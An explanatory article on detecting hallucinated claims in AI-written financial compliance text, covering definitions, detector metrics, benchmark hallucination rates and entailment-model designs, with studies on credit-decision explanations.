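# Detecting hallucinations in AI-generated financial compliance text with entailment models and related checks

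## What counts as a hallucination in compliance text?

Banks, brokers and investment advisers have to follow thousands of pages of rules and keep evidence that they did. Much of that work is reading and writing, and firms now give part of it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Staff ask models about rules ("Does this client need a new risk assessment?"). Investigators use them to draft suspicious activity reports (SARs), which a firm files with the authorities when it suspects money laundering or fraud. Analysts use them to explain the alerts that monitoring software raises about unusual transactions. Models also summarise filings, such as annual reports and prospectuses.

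Each of these tasks has a source, meaning the rules, records or filings that someone can check the text against. Here, a hallucination is a claim in generated text that the source contradicts or does not support. A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence may contain several. A detector is any automated check that flags claims or whole answers as probable hallucinations. Many detectors are entailment models, which estimate whether a source passage supports a claim. Others redo the arithmetic, use a second language model to judge the text, or look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it.

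### Why retrieved passages do not prevent unsupported claims

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. It learns these probabilities from a very large body of text, and no step in this procedure checks the finished sentence against a rulebook.

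Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to the model with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to moving from a closed-book to an open-book setting. RAG helps, but the model is still continuing from the text it is given, and the patterns it learned in training still affect its answer.

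The difficulties Magesh and colleagues describe in legal research also arise in financial regulation. Most search tools rank passages by how similar their wording is to the question, but whether a rule applies depends on jurisdiction, date and special conditions. Last year's version of a rule, for example, looks almost exactly like this year's. If a general rule appeared far more often in the training text, the model may follow it even when the retrieved passage gives a special rule that departs from it. Some questions can only be answered by combining several passages, and the model can combine them wrongly.

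One of their examples combines two of these failures. They asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool attributed a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, to him, so the answer was wrong even though the citation led to a genuine document.

Across about 200 questions, the commercial legal tools in that study hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools went on sale in 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the mechanism still applies. Tamber (2025), describing work at the search company Vectara, reported that models still often added unsupported information or contradicted the context, even when the context was relevant.

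### Support, truth and compliance

Someone who complains that a model hallucinated may mean that the source does not support a claim, that the claim is false, or that the text breaks the law. An invented case pulls these apart. A bank's customer asks its chat assistant why a transfer has stalled. The search returns a page of the bank's handbook on reporting deadlines and the case file on the transfer. The assistant replies:

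> We must report a suspicious transfer within 30 days. We keep a copy of every report for five years. We filed a report on your transfer on 9 March.

The handbook page gives a deadline of 30 days, so it fully supports the sentence about the deadline. But that sentence is false, because the regulator in this invented country cut the deadline to 15 days in January and nobody updated the handbook. The sentence about keeping copies is true but unsupported, because the record-keeping rule behind it appears in neither document. The sentence about the report of 9 March is true and the case file supports it, but it is by far the worst of the three, because the law here, as in the United States, forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

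A perfect detector of unsupported claims would flag the sentence about keeping copies, which is the only harmless one in the reply, and pass the other two.

Such a detector is worth building mainly because a machine can check whether the documents in hand support a statement. Truth depends on the current state of the law and of the world, while assessing compliance requires legal judgement about who will read the text and what the firm may tell them. Support also matters for its own sake, since a reviewer cannot responsibly sign off a statement whose origin nobody can find, even if it is true. Entailment models cannot keep a firm's handbook current or control what goes to customers, so a firm that checks support still has to do both.

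Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. They also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. An extrinsic hallucination can be true. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be right but is not in the source.

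Studies define hallucination differently, so the same sentence can count as a hallucination in one study but not in another. Magesh and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it is false or wrongly cites a source as support. They class a true statement without a citation as merely incomplete. Under their definition, applied sentence by sentence to the bank's reply, the outdated deadline is a hallucination and the sentence about keeping copies is not. A support check gives the opposite results. Anyone comparing published hallucination rates first has to find out what the researchers counted.

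### Kinds of error

The following invented examples cover the errors that matter most in compliance text.

| Error | Content of the source | Generated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The fund's annual charge is 0.45% | The fund charges 0.54% a year |
| Wrong period | Clients withdrew $2.1 billion in the second quarter | Clients withdrew $2.1 billion in the first half |
| Wrong entity | Alder Ltd sent six transfers to Birch Ltd | Birch Ltd sent six transfers to Alder Ltd |
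| Dropped qualifier | Firms must record calls that concern client orders | Firms must record calls |
| Invented rule | Nothing on staff certification | Rule 14.3 requires staff to recertify every year |
| Unsupported inference | The customer made nine cash deposits of just under $10,000 | The customer split the deposits to avoid a report |

Claims with wrong figures, periods or entities contradict the source but reuse nearly all of its words, so a check that only measures word overlap will pass them. A dropped qualifier is even harder to detect, because every word of the claim appears in the source but the claim is broader than the rule. A reader who acts on it may record too much, which is expensive, or, if a different qualifier is dropped, report too little.

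Invented rules are often the easiest hallucinations to expose, since a search for a made-up Rule 14.3 finds nothing. Magesh and colleagues likewise argue that in case law, a real citation attached to a claim it does not support is potentially more dangerous than a fabricated case, because the reader has to read and understand the document and compare it with the claim to spot the error.

The boundary between hallucination and acceptable text is least clear for inferences. A SAR is meant to set out a suspicion, so an investigator may properly write that a pattern of deposits is consistent with an attempt to avoid reporting. But the bank records don't support stating the customer's intention as fact. Careful reviewers could disagree about wordings in between, and what a detector flags depends on where its builders drew the line.

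An answer can also reach the right conclusion and still contain an error. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, give an example in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. A model rightly recommends refusing a mortgage but justifies the refusal with an income-to-loan threshold of 0.7, when the correct one is 0.6. Checking only the final answer would miss this error, but checking each claim might catch it, which is a good reason to split answers into claims before checking them.

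Omissions fall outside the definition. An answer that lists only two of a firm's three duties may contain no unsupported claims, so finding the missing duty requires a different kind of check.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose that a detector goes through 1,000 claims, of which 50 are hallucinations, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
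| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all claims that are hallucinations before any check, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of supported claims that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, 40 of 135, or about 30%. Most of the claims sent to reviewers are therefore false alarms, even with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

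Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If prevalence falls to 0.5%, 1,000 claims contain 5 hallucinations. The same detector catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 100 supported claims, so its precision drops to about 4%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), and is 0.43 in the table. It also changes with prevalence. A useless detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on a test set where half the claims are hallucinations, but about 0.10 at the table's 5% prevalence. Researchers often build test sets with far more hallucinations than ordinary work contains, and an F1 from such a set will overstate how well the detector would do in ordinary work. Plain accuracy is a worse measure, because a detector that never flags anything is correct on 95% of the claims in the table.

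Most detectors give each claim a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a claim is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold) summarizes this trade-off in one number. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspect than a random supported claim, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. Unlike precision and F1, AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, but calculating it requires examples of both hallucinations and supported claims. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) could not compute AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on a set of multi-part questions about regulatory filings because all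 of the model's labelled answers were hallucinations.

A detector with a high AUROC can perform poorly at the thresholds a firm would use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that flag half of everything. Pawar and colleagues therefore also report recall at fixed false positive rates between 1% and 15%. They do so because missed fabrications can harm customers and institutions, and false alarms use up human reviewers' limited time.

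### How often current models make unsupported claims

The most relevant late-2026 figures come from legal work. The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, built by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis with the legal AI company Harvey, tests models as agents on 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. In a typical task of this kind, the model receives the contracts of a company up for sale and must report which clauses a change of owner would trigger. Three models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) grade the result against a list of criteria, and a further check compares every document the model produces with the source documents. A hallucination counts as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

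| Model that wrote the text (effort setting) | Criteria passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 92.5% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Medium) | 89.3% | 0.56 |
| Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 |

At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra on its high setting makes about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks, and Muse Spark 1.3 makes about 200. Yet Muse Spark passes the largest share of the criteria in the table. Work can look thorough without being supported, so a firm that picks its model on the quality of the drafts could pick the one that needs the most checking. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both have higher counts at the maximum computing effort than at the lower setting, though for Astra the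 difference is only a handful of errors.

These counts are per document, but a detector checks individual claims. If we assume a report contains 150 claims, 0.75 material hallucinations per report is a prevalence of 0.5%, the level at which the detector in the worked example had a precision of about 4%. For GPT-6.2 Astra on its high setting, the same calculation gives a prevalence of 0.02%. Both figures exclude minor hallucinations and any that the check missed. Still, as models improve and hallucinations get rarer, a detector with a fixed false positive rate produces more false alarms for each hallucination it finds.

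Results from a year earlier, on a different test, looked much worse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Google, 2025) reports grounding accuracy of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 74.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer version with a better overall score can be worse at keeping to its source, so a firm that upgrades its model has reason to test grounding again.

Guessing without a source is a separate problem, and the published rates for it are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions in fields that include business and law. Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. Gemini 4 Carbon (on medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest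 rates, at 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra brought the rate down from 92% to 51% on the older version of the test.

A rate of 51% is a share of the questions a model does not get right, not of all its answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and has a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of its answers are wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. A model could reach a rate of zero by refusing every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%.

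A model can do well when working from documents and poorly when answering from memory. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort makes 0.03 material hallucinations per task in Artificial Analysis's legal tests, which supply the documents. When asked to answer from memory, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance on about half of the questions it did not get right. A compliance department may see both behaviors from the same model, depending on whether the search found the right passage.

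## How does an entailment model decide whether a source supports a claim?

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). To check a compliance answer, a detector uses passages from the source as premises and claims from the answer as hypotheses. The model usually sees one passage and one claim at a time, so the verdict on a whole answer also depends on how the software splits the two texts and combines the results.

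### The procedure, step by step

Suppose that an invented rulebook contains this passage:

> A firm must report a material error to the regulator within five business days of finding it. Firms must keep a copy of each report for six years. Each report must name the officer responsible.

A language model answers a question about it:

> Firms must report material errors to the regulator within five days of finding them. They must keep a copy of each report for six years. They must also notify the clients affected.

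The sentence about copies is correct. The deadline has lost the word "business", and the duty to notify clients appears nowhere in the passage.

The detector starts by splitting the answer into claims, here one per sentence. A language model usually does the splitting, and it may correct a mistake as it does so, for instance by restoring the missing word "business". In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) therefore tell the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong. They also cap the number of claims at ten, so part of a long answer would go unchecked.

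Each claim then has to make sense on its own. For example, "They must also notify the clients affected" becomes "Firms must notify the clients affected by a material error". Exact copying makes this harder, and Oukelmoun and colleagues say the main bottleneck in their system is pronouns separated from the nouns they refer to, which produce false contradictions. The benefit of rewriting is uncertain, however. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) had GPT-4 make claims self-contained. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but this did not raise the average accuracy of any checker they tried. They still expect the step to matter in RAG, where the software needs a clear claim to search with.

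Next, the detector selects passages from the source to compare with the claim. It can check every sentence of a three-sentence source, but it has to search a long rulebook first. The method in *HalluScan* (2026) keeps only the passage most similar to each claim. If the search misses the right rule, the entailment model will probably label the claim "neutral", and the detector will flag it even though the rulebook supports it.

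The model returns three probabilities for each passage-claim pair. The table gives invented values for the source sentence that most strongly entails each claim.

| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must report material errors within five days | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Firms must keep a copy of each report for six years | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Firms must notify the clients affected by a material error | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

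Finally, the detector flags every claim whose entailment probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches the invented duty but misses the wrong deadline.

The model may have missed this because it learned that dropping a modifier usually keeps a sentence true in everyday language. For example, someone who bought five red apples bought five apples. But in "five business days", the modifier changes how to count. If a firm finds an error on a Thursday, five business days end the following Thursday, while five calendar days end on Tuesday. Dropping "business" only makes the firm report early, but changing "five days" to "five business days" would make it report late.

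### What happens inside the model

Most entailment models are cross-encoders, which join the premise and hypothesis into one sequence with a separator between them. At each layer, every token of the hypothesis can draw on every token of the premise, so the model can compare "five days" directly with "five business days". Another method takes less computation. It turns each text into a list of numbers separately and measures how close the lists are. This works well for finding passages on the same topic, but it can score a rule and its negation as similar because they share a topic.

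At the end, a small output layer produces one number each for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(entailment) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

Here z_E, z_N and z_C are the three numbers. For example, values of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model is fast because it generates no text, but a reviewer who wants to know why a claim failed has only the passages and their scores to work from.

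The model learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled. SNLI, an early collection of these pairs, uses sentences from image captions. Later collections include MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, and VitaminC, which uses revisions to Wikipedia pages, where a small edit can turn a supported statement into a false one. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports its best results from a model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC. Many recent detectors, including the one by Oukelmoun and colleagues, use DeBERTa-v3-large, a network with 435 million parameters. *From RAG to Reality* (Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov, 2025) uses a version already trained on more than 800,000 pairs.

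Little of this training text resembles regulation. *Privacy Washing* (2026) cites a DeBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI that answered only 66% of questions correctly in a test on statute law, although such models score above 90% on general benchmarks.

### Why the neutral verdict matters most

An invented rule rarely contradicts the source. The rulebook in the example has nothing on whether firms must notify clients, so the correct verdict is neutral. A detector that flagged only contradictions would miss this claim and most other invented rules.

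For this reason, many designs treat "neutral" and "contradicted" as a single class. Tang and colleagues train their model with only two labels, supported and unsupported. Laban and colleagues use only the entailment probability, and adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities did not improve their best model's results. Reviewers may still want to know which of the two labels applies, since a contradicted claim needs correcting while a neutral one may only need a source.

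The line between entailment and neutrality is the hardest to draw. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-labelled 400 examples from non-disclosure agreements under a strict logical definition. A premise entails a hypothesis if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false, and contradicts it if the two cannot both be true. Everything else is neutral. This moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral. In one, the premise is that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. A lawyer would probably accept that the hypothesis follows, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose.

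Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels and disagreed mostly about this boundary. Entailment models have trouble with it too. Galimzianova and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large on claims from a scientific research assistant. On their development set, the model recognized 82% of contradicted claims but only 60% of unverifiable ones. It labeled most of the unverifiable claims it missed as entailed, which in a compliance check would mean passing an unsupported rule.

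Under the strict logical definition of entailment, a detector should flag many inferences that any compliance officer would accept. A looser definition lets the model fill in assumptions, some of which will be wrong.

### Combining the scores

Let E(i, j) be the probability that source passage i entails claim j. The usual rule gives each claim the score of its best passage:

s(j) = the maximum of E(i, j) over all passages i

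The answer's score is then the mean of s(j) over its claims. Laban and colleagues use this rule in the simpler of their two detectors. *HalluScan* subtracts the mean entailment from one to get its hallucination score.

Taking the maximum makes sense because a claim needs support from only one place. But each extra comparison gives the model another chance to wrongly score the claim as supported. If an irrelevant sentence has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and these errors are independent, then a source of 200 irrelevant sentences has an 87% chance of containing at least one that does. Laban and colleagues' other detector is meant to reduce this problem by learning from the full distribution of a claim's scores. Searching for relevant passages first also helps, but the search can miss the right one.

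A different weakness of the mean is that it hides a single bad claim. The three claims in the example score 0.83, 0.97 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.61, so the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5 even though it contains an invented duty. Adding seven more claims that each score 0.95 would raise the mean to 0.85. An invented rule therefore gets through more easily when the rest of the answer is long and accurate.

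*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text, suggests taking the minimum score instead, which is 0.04 in the example. This causes more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag 88% of answers that consist of 20 supported claims. For compliance work, it seems better to show the reviewer which claims failed than to combine the scores.

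Thresholds vary between systems too. Laban and colleagues tune one for each dataset, while Tang and colleagues use 0.5 everywhere so that their model can work on new material without adjustment. They report that most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change of threshold has little effect. In that case, a firm that wants far fewer false alarms may have to change the model rather than the threshold.

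### When one passage is not enough

Rulebooks often spread a duty over several sentences. One sentence might require Category 2 firms to file a return every quarter, and another might define Category 2 firms as those that hold client money. The claim that firms holding client money must file every quarter follows from the two sentences together, but not from either alone. A detector that compares the claim with one sentence at a time will give it two low scores and flag it, even though it is correct.

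Longer passages can help when the evidence for a claim is spread across several sentences. Laban and colleagues found that blocks of two adjacent sentences worked about as well as single sentences, but such blocks can't include a definition of Category 2 that is forty pages away. Tang and colleagues address this problem in training. They use GPT-4 to write two sentences that support a fact only in combination, then a document that contains both and a version that leaves one out. They train the model on the same claim with each document, to teach it that only the complete one supports the claim.

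The premise can also be the entire source, but entailment models handle long premises badly. Laban and colleagues show a three-sentence summary in which the last sentence has no support. When the model compares individual sentences, the best entailment scores for the three are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, but when it compares the whole article with the whole summary, the score is 0.91. *TRUE* reports that the best methods all got worse once the source exceeded 200 tokens. Many models also have a fixed input limit. The non-disclosure agreements in *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) average 2,254 tokens, and 86% of them exceed the 512-token limit of the paper's model, which is based on the language model BERT.

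Koreeda and Manning also looked at contract features that might confuse such a model. For example, some contracts let the recipient share information only with its "Representatives", and whether these include outside advisers depends on a definition elsewhere. The researchers expected such references to cause errors, but accuracy was no lower with them. However, in every example with a reference, the correct label was the most common one for that question, so the model could have been right without consulting the definition.

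Exceptions reduced accuracy far more. A contract may forbid disclosure to anyone and then allow it to employees. The model did reasonably well when the correct label was the usual one for the question. When it was the less usual one, accuracy was 72% without a distant exception and zero with one, although there were few such cases. Taking the maximum score makes this problem worse. If one rule requires firms to record client calls and another exempts small firms, the general rule strongly entails "All firms must record client calls", so the detector accepts that claim despite the exemption. Checking separately for contradictions may not help, because the exemption might only read "Rule 12 does not apply to small firms", which doesn't contradict the claim unless the detector also knows what Rule 12 requires.

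Conditional duties cause similar trouble. "If a client's risk rating rises, the firm must renew its checks within 30 days" does not entail "The firm must renew its checks within 30 days", but nearly all the words match. If the answer is about a client whose rating has risen, the claim is correct, but showing this takes both the rule and the client's file. Tang and colleagues assume that a single document can support each claim. That assumption often fails for compliance advice, much of which applies a general rule to a particular client. Tang and colleagues suggest joining the documents into one premise, which makes the premise longer.

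### From FactCC to a production service

The first attempts to use entailment models for this purpose went badly. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested a BERT model trained on MNLI on machine-written news summaries. It scored 51.5% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. Guessing would score 50%. They trained their own model, FactCC, on artificial errors, which software created by swapping names, numbers or pronouns in sentences from news articles, or by inserting a "not". FactCC compared each summary sentence with the whole article and scored 74.2%.

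Two years later, Laban and colleagues showed that ordinary entailment models could judge whether a source supports a claim if the premises were short. With an MNLI model and their simpler combination rule, balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole documents to 71.2% on blocks of two sentences. *TRUE* then extended the comparison to dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.815. A method that generates questions from the text and checks whether the source gives the same answers did almost as well. Averaging the scores of the three best methods raised the average AUROC to 0.860, so the methods were making different mistakes.

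By 2024, the main concern was cost. Tang and colleagues' best model, which has 770 million parameters, nearly matched GPT-4 on a test of about 13,000 claims. The test cost $0.24 to run with their model and $107 with GPT-4.

Microsoft put an entailment model into a commercial service in the same year. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which combines DeBERTa, retrained on longer documents, with two other detectors. One looks for names and other entities that are missing from the source, and the other marks suspect words. Decision trees trained on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 combine the three results into a single score. Checking entities alone would not have been enough, since only 5% of the source-contradicting errors in the team's sample involved new entities. The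 entailment model took 1.2 seconds per request, compared with 7.9 seconds for GPT-4. In a test on 630 summary points, the service flagged 25, and a human reviewer agreed with 15 of them.

### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed the parts of the system around the entailment model. Galimzianova and colleagues found that DeBERTa, further trained on the task's data, did better than a more elaborate system that also measured text similarity. It also did better than Qwen3-8B, a small general language model, prompted with a few examples.

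Researchers disagree about how finely to split an answer. Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025) object in *FACTOID* that splitting destroys the links between facts. Their example is a sentence in which President Obama rules out sending troops to Ukraine, though the source attributes the statement to President Biden. If the sentence is split into small enough pieces, the piece about troops passes. The same could happen to "The bank closed the account because the customer refused to explain the transfers" if the records support the closure and the refusal but not that one caused the other. Rawte and colleagues also complain that a standard entailment model labels the Obama sentence neutral. That matters less, since a detector that treats neutral claims as unsupported would flag it anyway.

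Tang and colleagues found that splitting each sentence into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and lowered the average accuracy of their own best model by 1.4 points. They conclude that splitting isn't worth the extra cost.

Oukelmoun and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, make the opposite choice. Their system, HallDetect, splits the answer into claims and cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. For each claim, DeBERTa-v3-large finds the passage that most strongly entails it and, separately, the passage that most strongly contradicts it. The claim's score is the difference:

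score(j) = highest entailment − highest contradiction

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the scores (the nth root of the product of n scores) and flags the answer if that mean is 0.5 or less.

This works well for clear contradictions, but the outcome for an invented rule can depend on very small differences in probability. If the values in the earlier table are also the highest anywhere in the source, the invented duty to notify clients scores 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01. The other two claims score 0.77 and 0.96, so the geometric mean is 0.19 and HallDetect flags the answer. If the answer also contained seven supported claims that scored 0.9 each, the mean would rise to 0.57 and the answer would pass. But if the duty's contradiction probability were 0.05 instead of 0.03, its score would be negative and HallDetect would flag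 the answer however long it was.

The fixed number of pieces also limits the method on long sources. It splits a 320-sentence chapter into pieces of at least 20 sentences, but entailment models work best with short premises. A firm would first need to search for the relevant rules.

On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the inconsistent ones, depending on whether Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B split the summaries. The same entailment model caught 52% when it compared the whole summary with the whole article. HallDetect's precision was lower, at 58% to 64% compared with 83%. Its F1 was 0.73 to 0.77. Flagging every summary would have scored about 0.68, because about 52% of this set are inconsistent according to *TRUE*. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that HallDetect leans towards flagging. They haven't yet compared it with Tang and colleagues' model, or measured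 the effect of splitting the answer separately from the effect of splitting the source.

A stricter design replaces the entailment model with formal logic. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues use a language model to translate the contract and the hypothesis into logical formulas, and a program called Z3 then checks whether the hypothesis follows from the contract. When they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a label directly, it wrongly labelled a neutral hypothesis as entailed in 20.3% of all examples. With Claude translating and Z3 checking the logic, that fell to 3.9%, while the opposite error rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. The results depend heavily on the translation. With formulas written by DeepSeek-V3.2, Z3 gave the right label only 45.3% of the time, slightly less than always choosing the most common label would have achieved.

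## How accurate are entailment models on financial text?

Researchers at American Express and JPMorgan have tested entailment models on financial text, though neither team used regulations. American Express checked explanations of credit decisions, and JPMorgan checked statements about company reports and earnings calls. In both tests, models trained only on general text made many mistakes. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) helped enormously in the American Express test but only slightly in the JPMorgan test, and the reason for this difference matters to any firm that wants to train its own detector.

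### The American Express study

In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave three small language models the records of 100 loan applicants from a public German dataset. Each model classified every applicant and then listed its reasons. Llama-3.2-3B gave 862 reasons, Phi-3.5-mini 515 and Gemma-2-2B 495, for a total of 1,872.

Two authors labelled every point and took disagreements to senior colleagues. They marked 72 points (3.9%) as factually wrong. Another 329 (17.6%) were causally wrong, meaning that the stated reason supports the opposite conclusion, as when a model cites an applicant's low savings in favour of a loan. Even when few sentences contain errors, many documents can contain at least one. *Exploring the Reliability of Self-explanation and its Relationship with Classification* (Yuan, Zhang and Ma, 2025), an earlier paper on the same dataset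 and the same three models, found at least one factual error in 16% to 32% of explanations, depending on the model and the type of case.

The factual check tests whether the applicant's record (the premise) implies the reasoning point (the hypothesis). Wu and colleagues tried three entailment models and several general language models. They asked the general models for a yes or no answer. The table shows some of the results.

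| Detector | F1, untuned | AUROC, untuned | F1, fine-tuned | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| BART-large | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.80 | not tested | not tested |

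### How a good AUROC and a poor F1 can coexist

Untuned DeBERTa has an AUROC of 0.84, which means it ranks a random correct point as more suspect than a random error 16% of the time. But there are 1,800 correct points and only 72 errors. If all the points are sorted from most to least suspect, an error has on average about 290 correct points (16% of 1,800) ahead of it.

Wu and colleagues report F1 and balanced accuracy but not recall or false positive rates. Both can be estimated from the published scores, given that 72 of the 1,872 points were errors. DeBERTa caught about 29 of the 72 errors (40% recall) and raised about 100 false alarms (a 6% false positive rate). GPT-4o caught about 44 errors and raised about 160 false alarms. Both models had a precision of about 22%, so GPT-4o found more errors largely because it flagged more points.

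If half of the points had been errors, DeBERTa's recall and false positive rate would have given an F1 of 0.55 instead of 0.28. A different threshold would probably not have produced a good F1, because the area under DeBERTa's precision-recall curve was only 0.30. That area is roughly the model's average precision as the threshold is lowered until every error is caught.

The detectors did worse on the causal check, in which the premise is the reasoning point and the hypothesis is the model's decision. Flagging every point would give an F1 of about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.31, and the untuned entailment models scored 0.34 to 0.37.

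### The missing neutral class

Part of the trouble may come from the scoring rule. Wu and colleagues discard the neutral probability and rescale those of entailment (Pe) and contradiction (Pc):

score = Pe / (Pe + Pc)

They flag a claim if its score is below 0.5, which happens only when contradiction is more probable than entailment. Suppose an explanation says an applicant has paid off a mortgage, and the record contains nothing about mortgages. The entailment model might return 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral, which means the record almost certainly doesn't settle the matter. But the score leaves out the neutral probability, so it is 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67 and the claim passes. If the entailment and contradiction probabilities were swapped, the score would be 0.33 and the detector would flag the claim. HallDetect has a similar weakness with invented rules.

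The rule comes from SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares a text with other texts sampled from the same language model. *Preemptive Hallucination Reduction* (2025) gives the method's formula, which averages the score over all the samples, so one near-tie has limited influence. In the American Express study, the result depends on a single comparison.

Dropping the neutral class makes more sense for the causal check than for the factual one. A single reason such as low savings hardly ever entails a refusal, so a strict check would flag nearly everything. It is more useful to check whether the reason counts for or against refusal. For facts, the usual rule of flagging any claim with a low entailment probability would catch the invented mortgage, but it would probably also flag more correct claims that paraphrase the record loosely. Wu and colleagues report no results with the neutral class kept,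 so we can't tell how many of the errors DeBERTa missed were neutral.

### Does fine-tuning work as well as it seems?

After fine-tuning, the three entailment models reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.84 on facts and 0.91 to 0.92 on causal errors. Judging by its scores on facts, RoBERTa caught about 61 of the 72 errors and raised a dozen false alarms. LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, did about as well, scoring 0.79 to 0.85. Training only the last layer did much worse, scoring 0.19 to 0.45.

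Some of this gain may have little to do with finance. The fine-tuned entailment models learned from two labels, neither of them neutral, so an invented fact counted as a contradiction.

A more serious doubt is that the test data may have included applicants who also appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation, splitting the points into three parts and testing on each part after training on the other two. They describe no step to keep all the points about one applicant in the same part. There are about 19 points per applicant, because three models explained the same 100 cases. If the split was random, then for almost every test point, the training data contained other points about the same applicant, often about the same fact.

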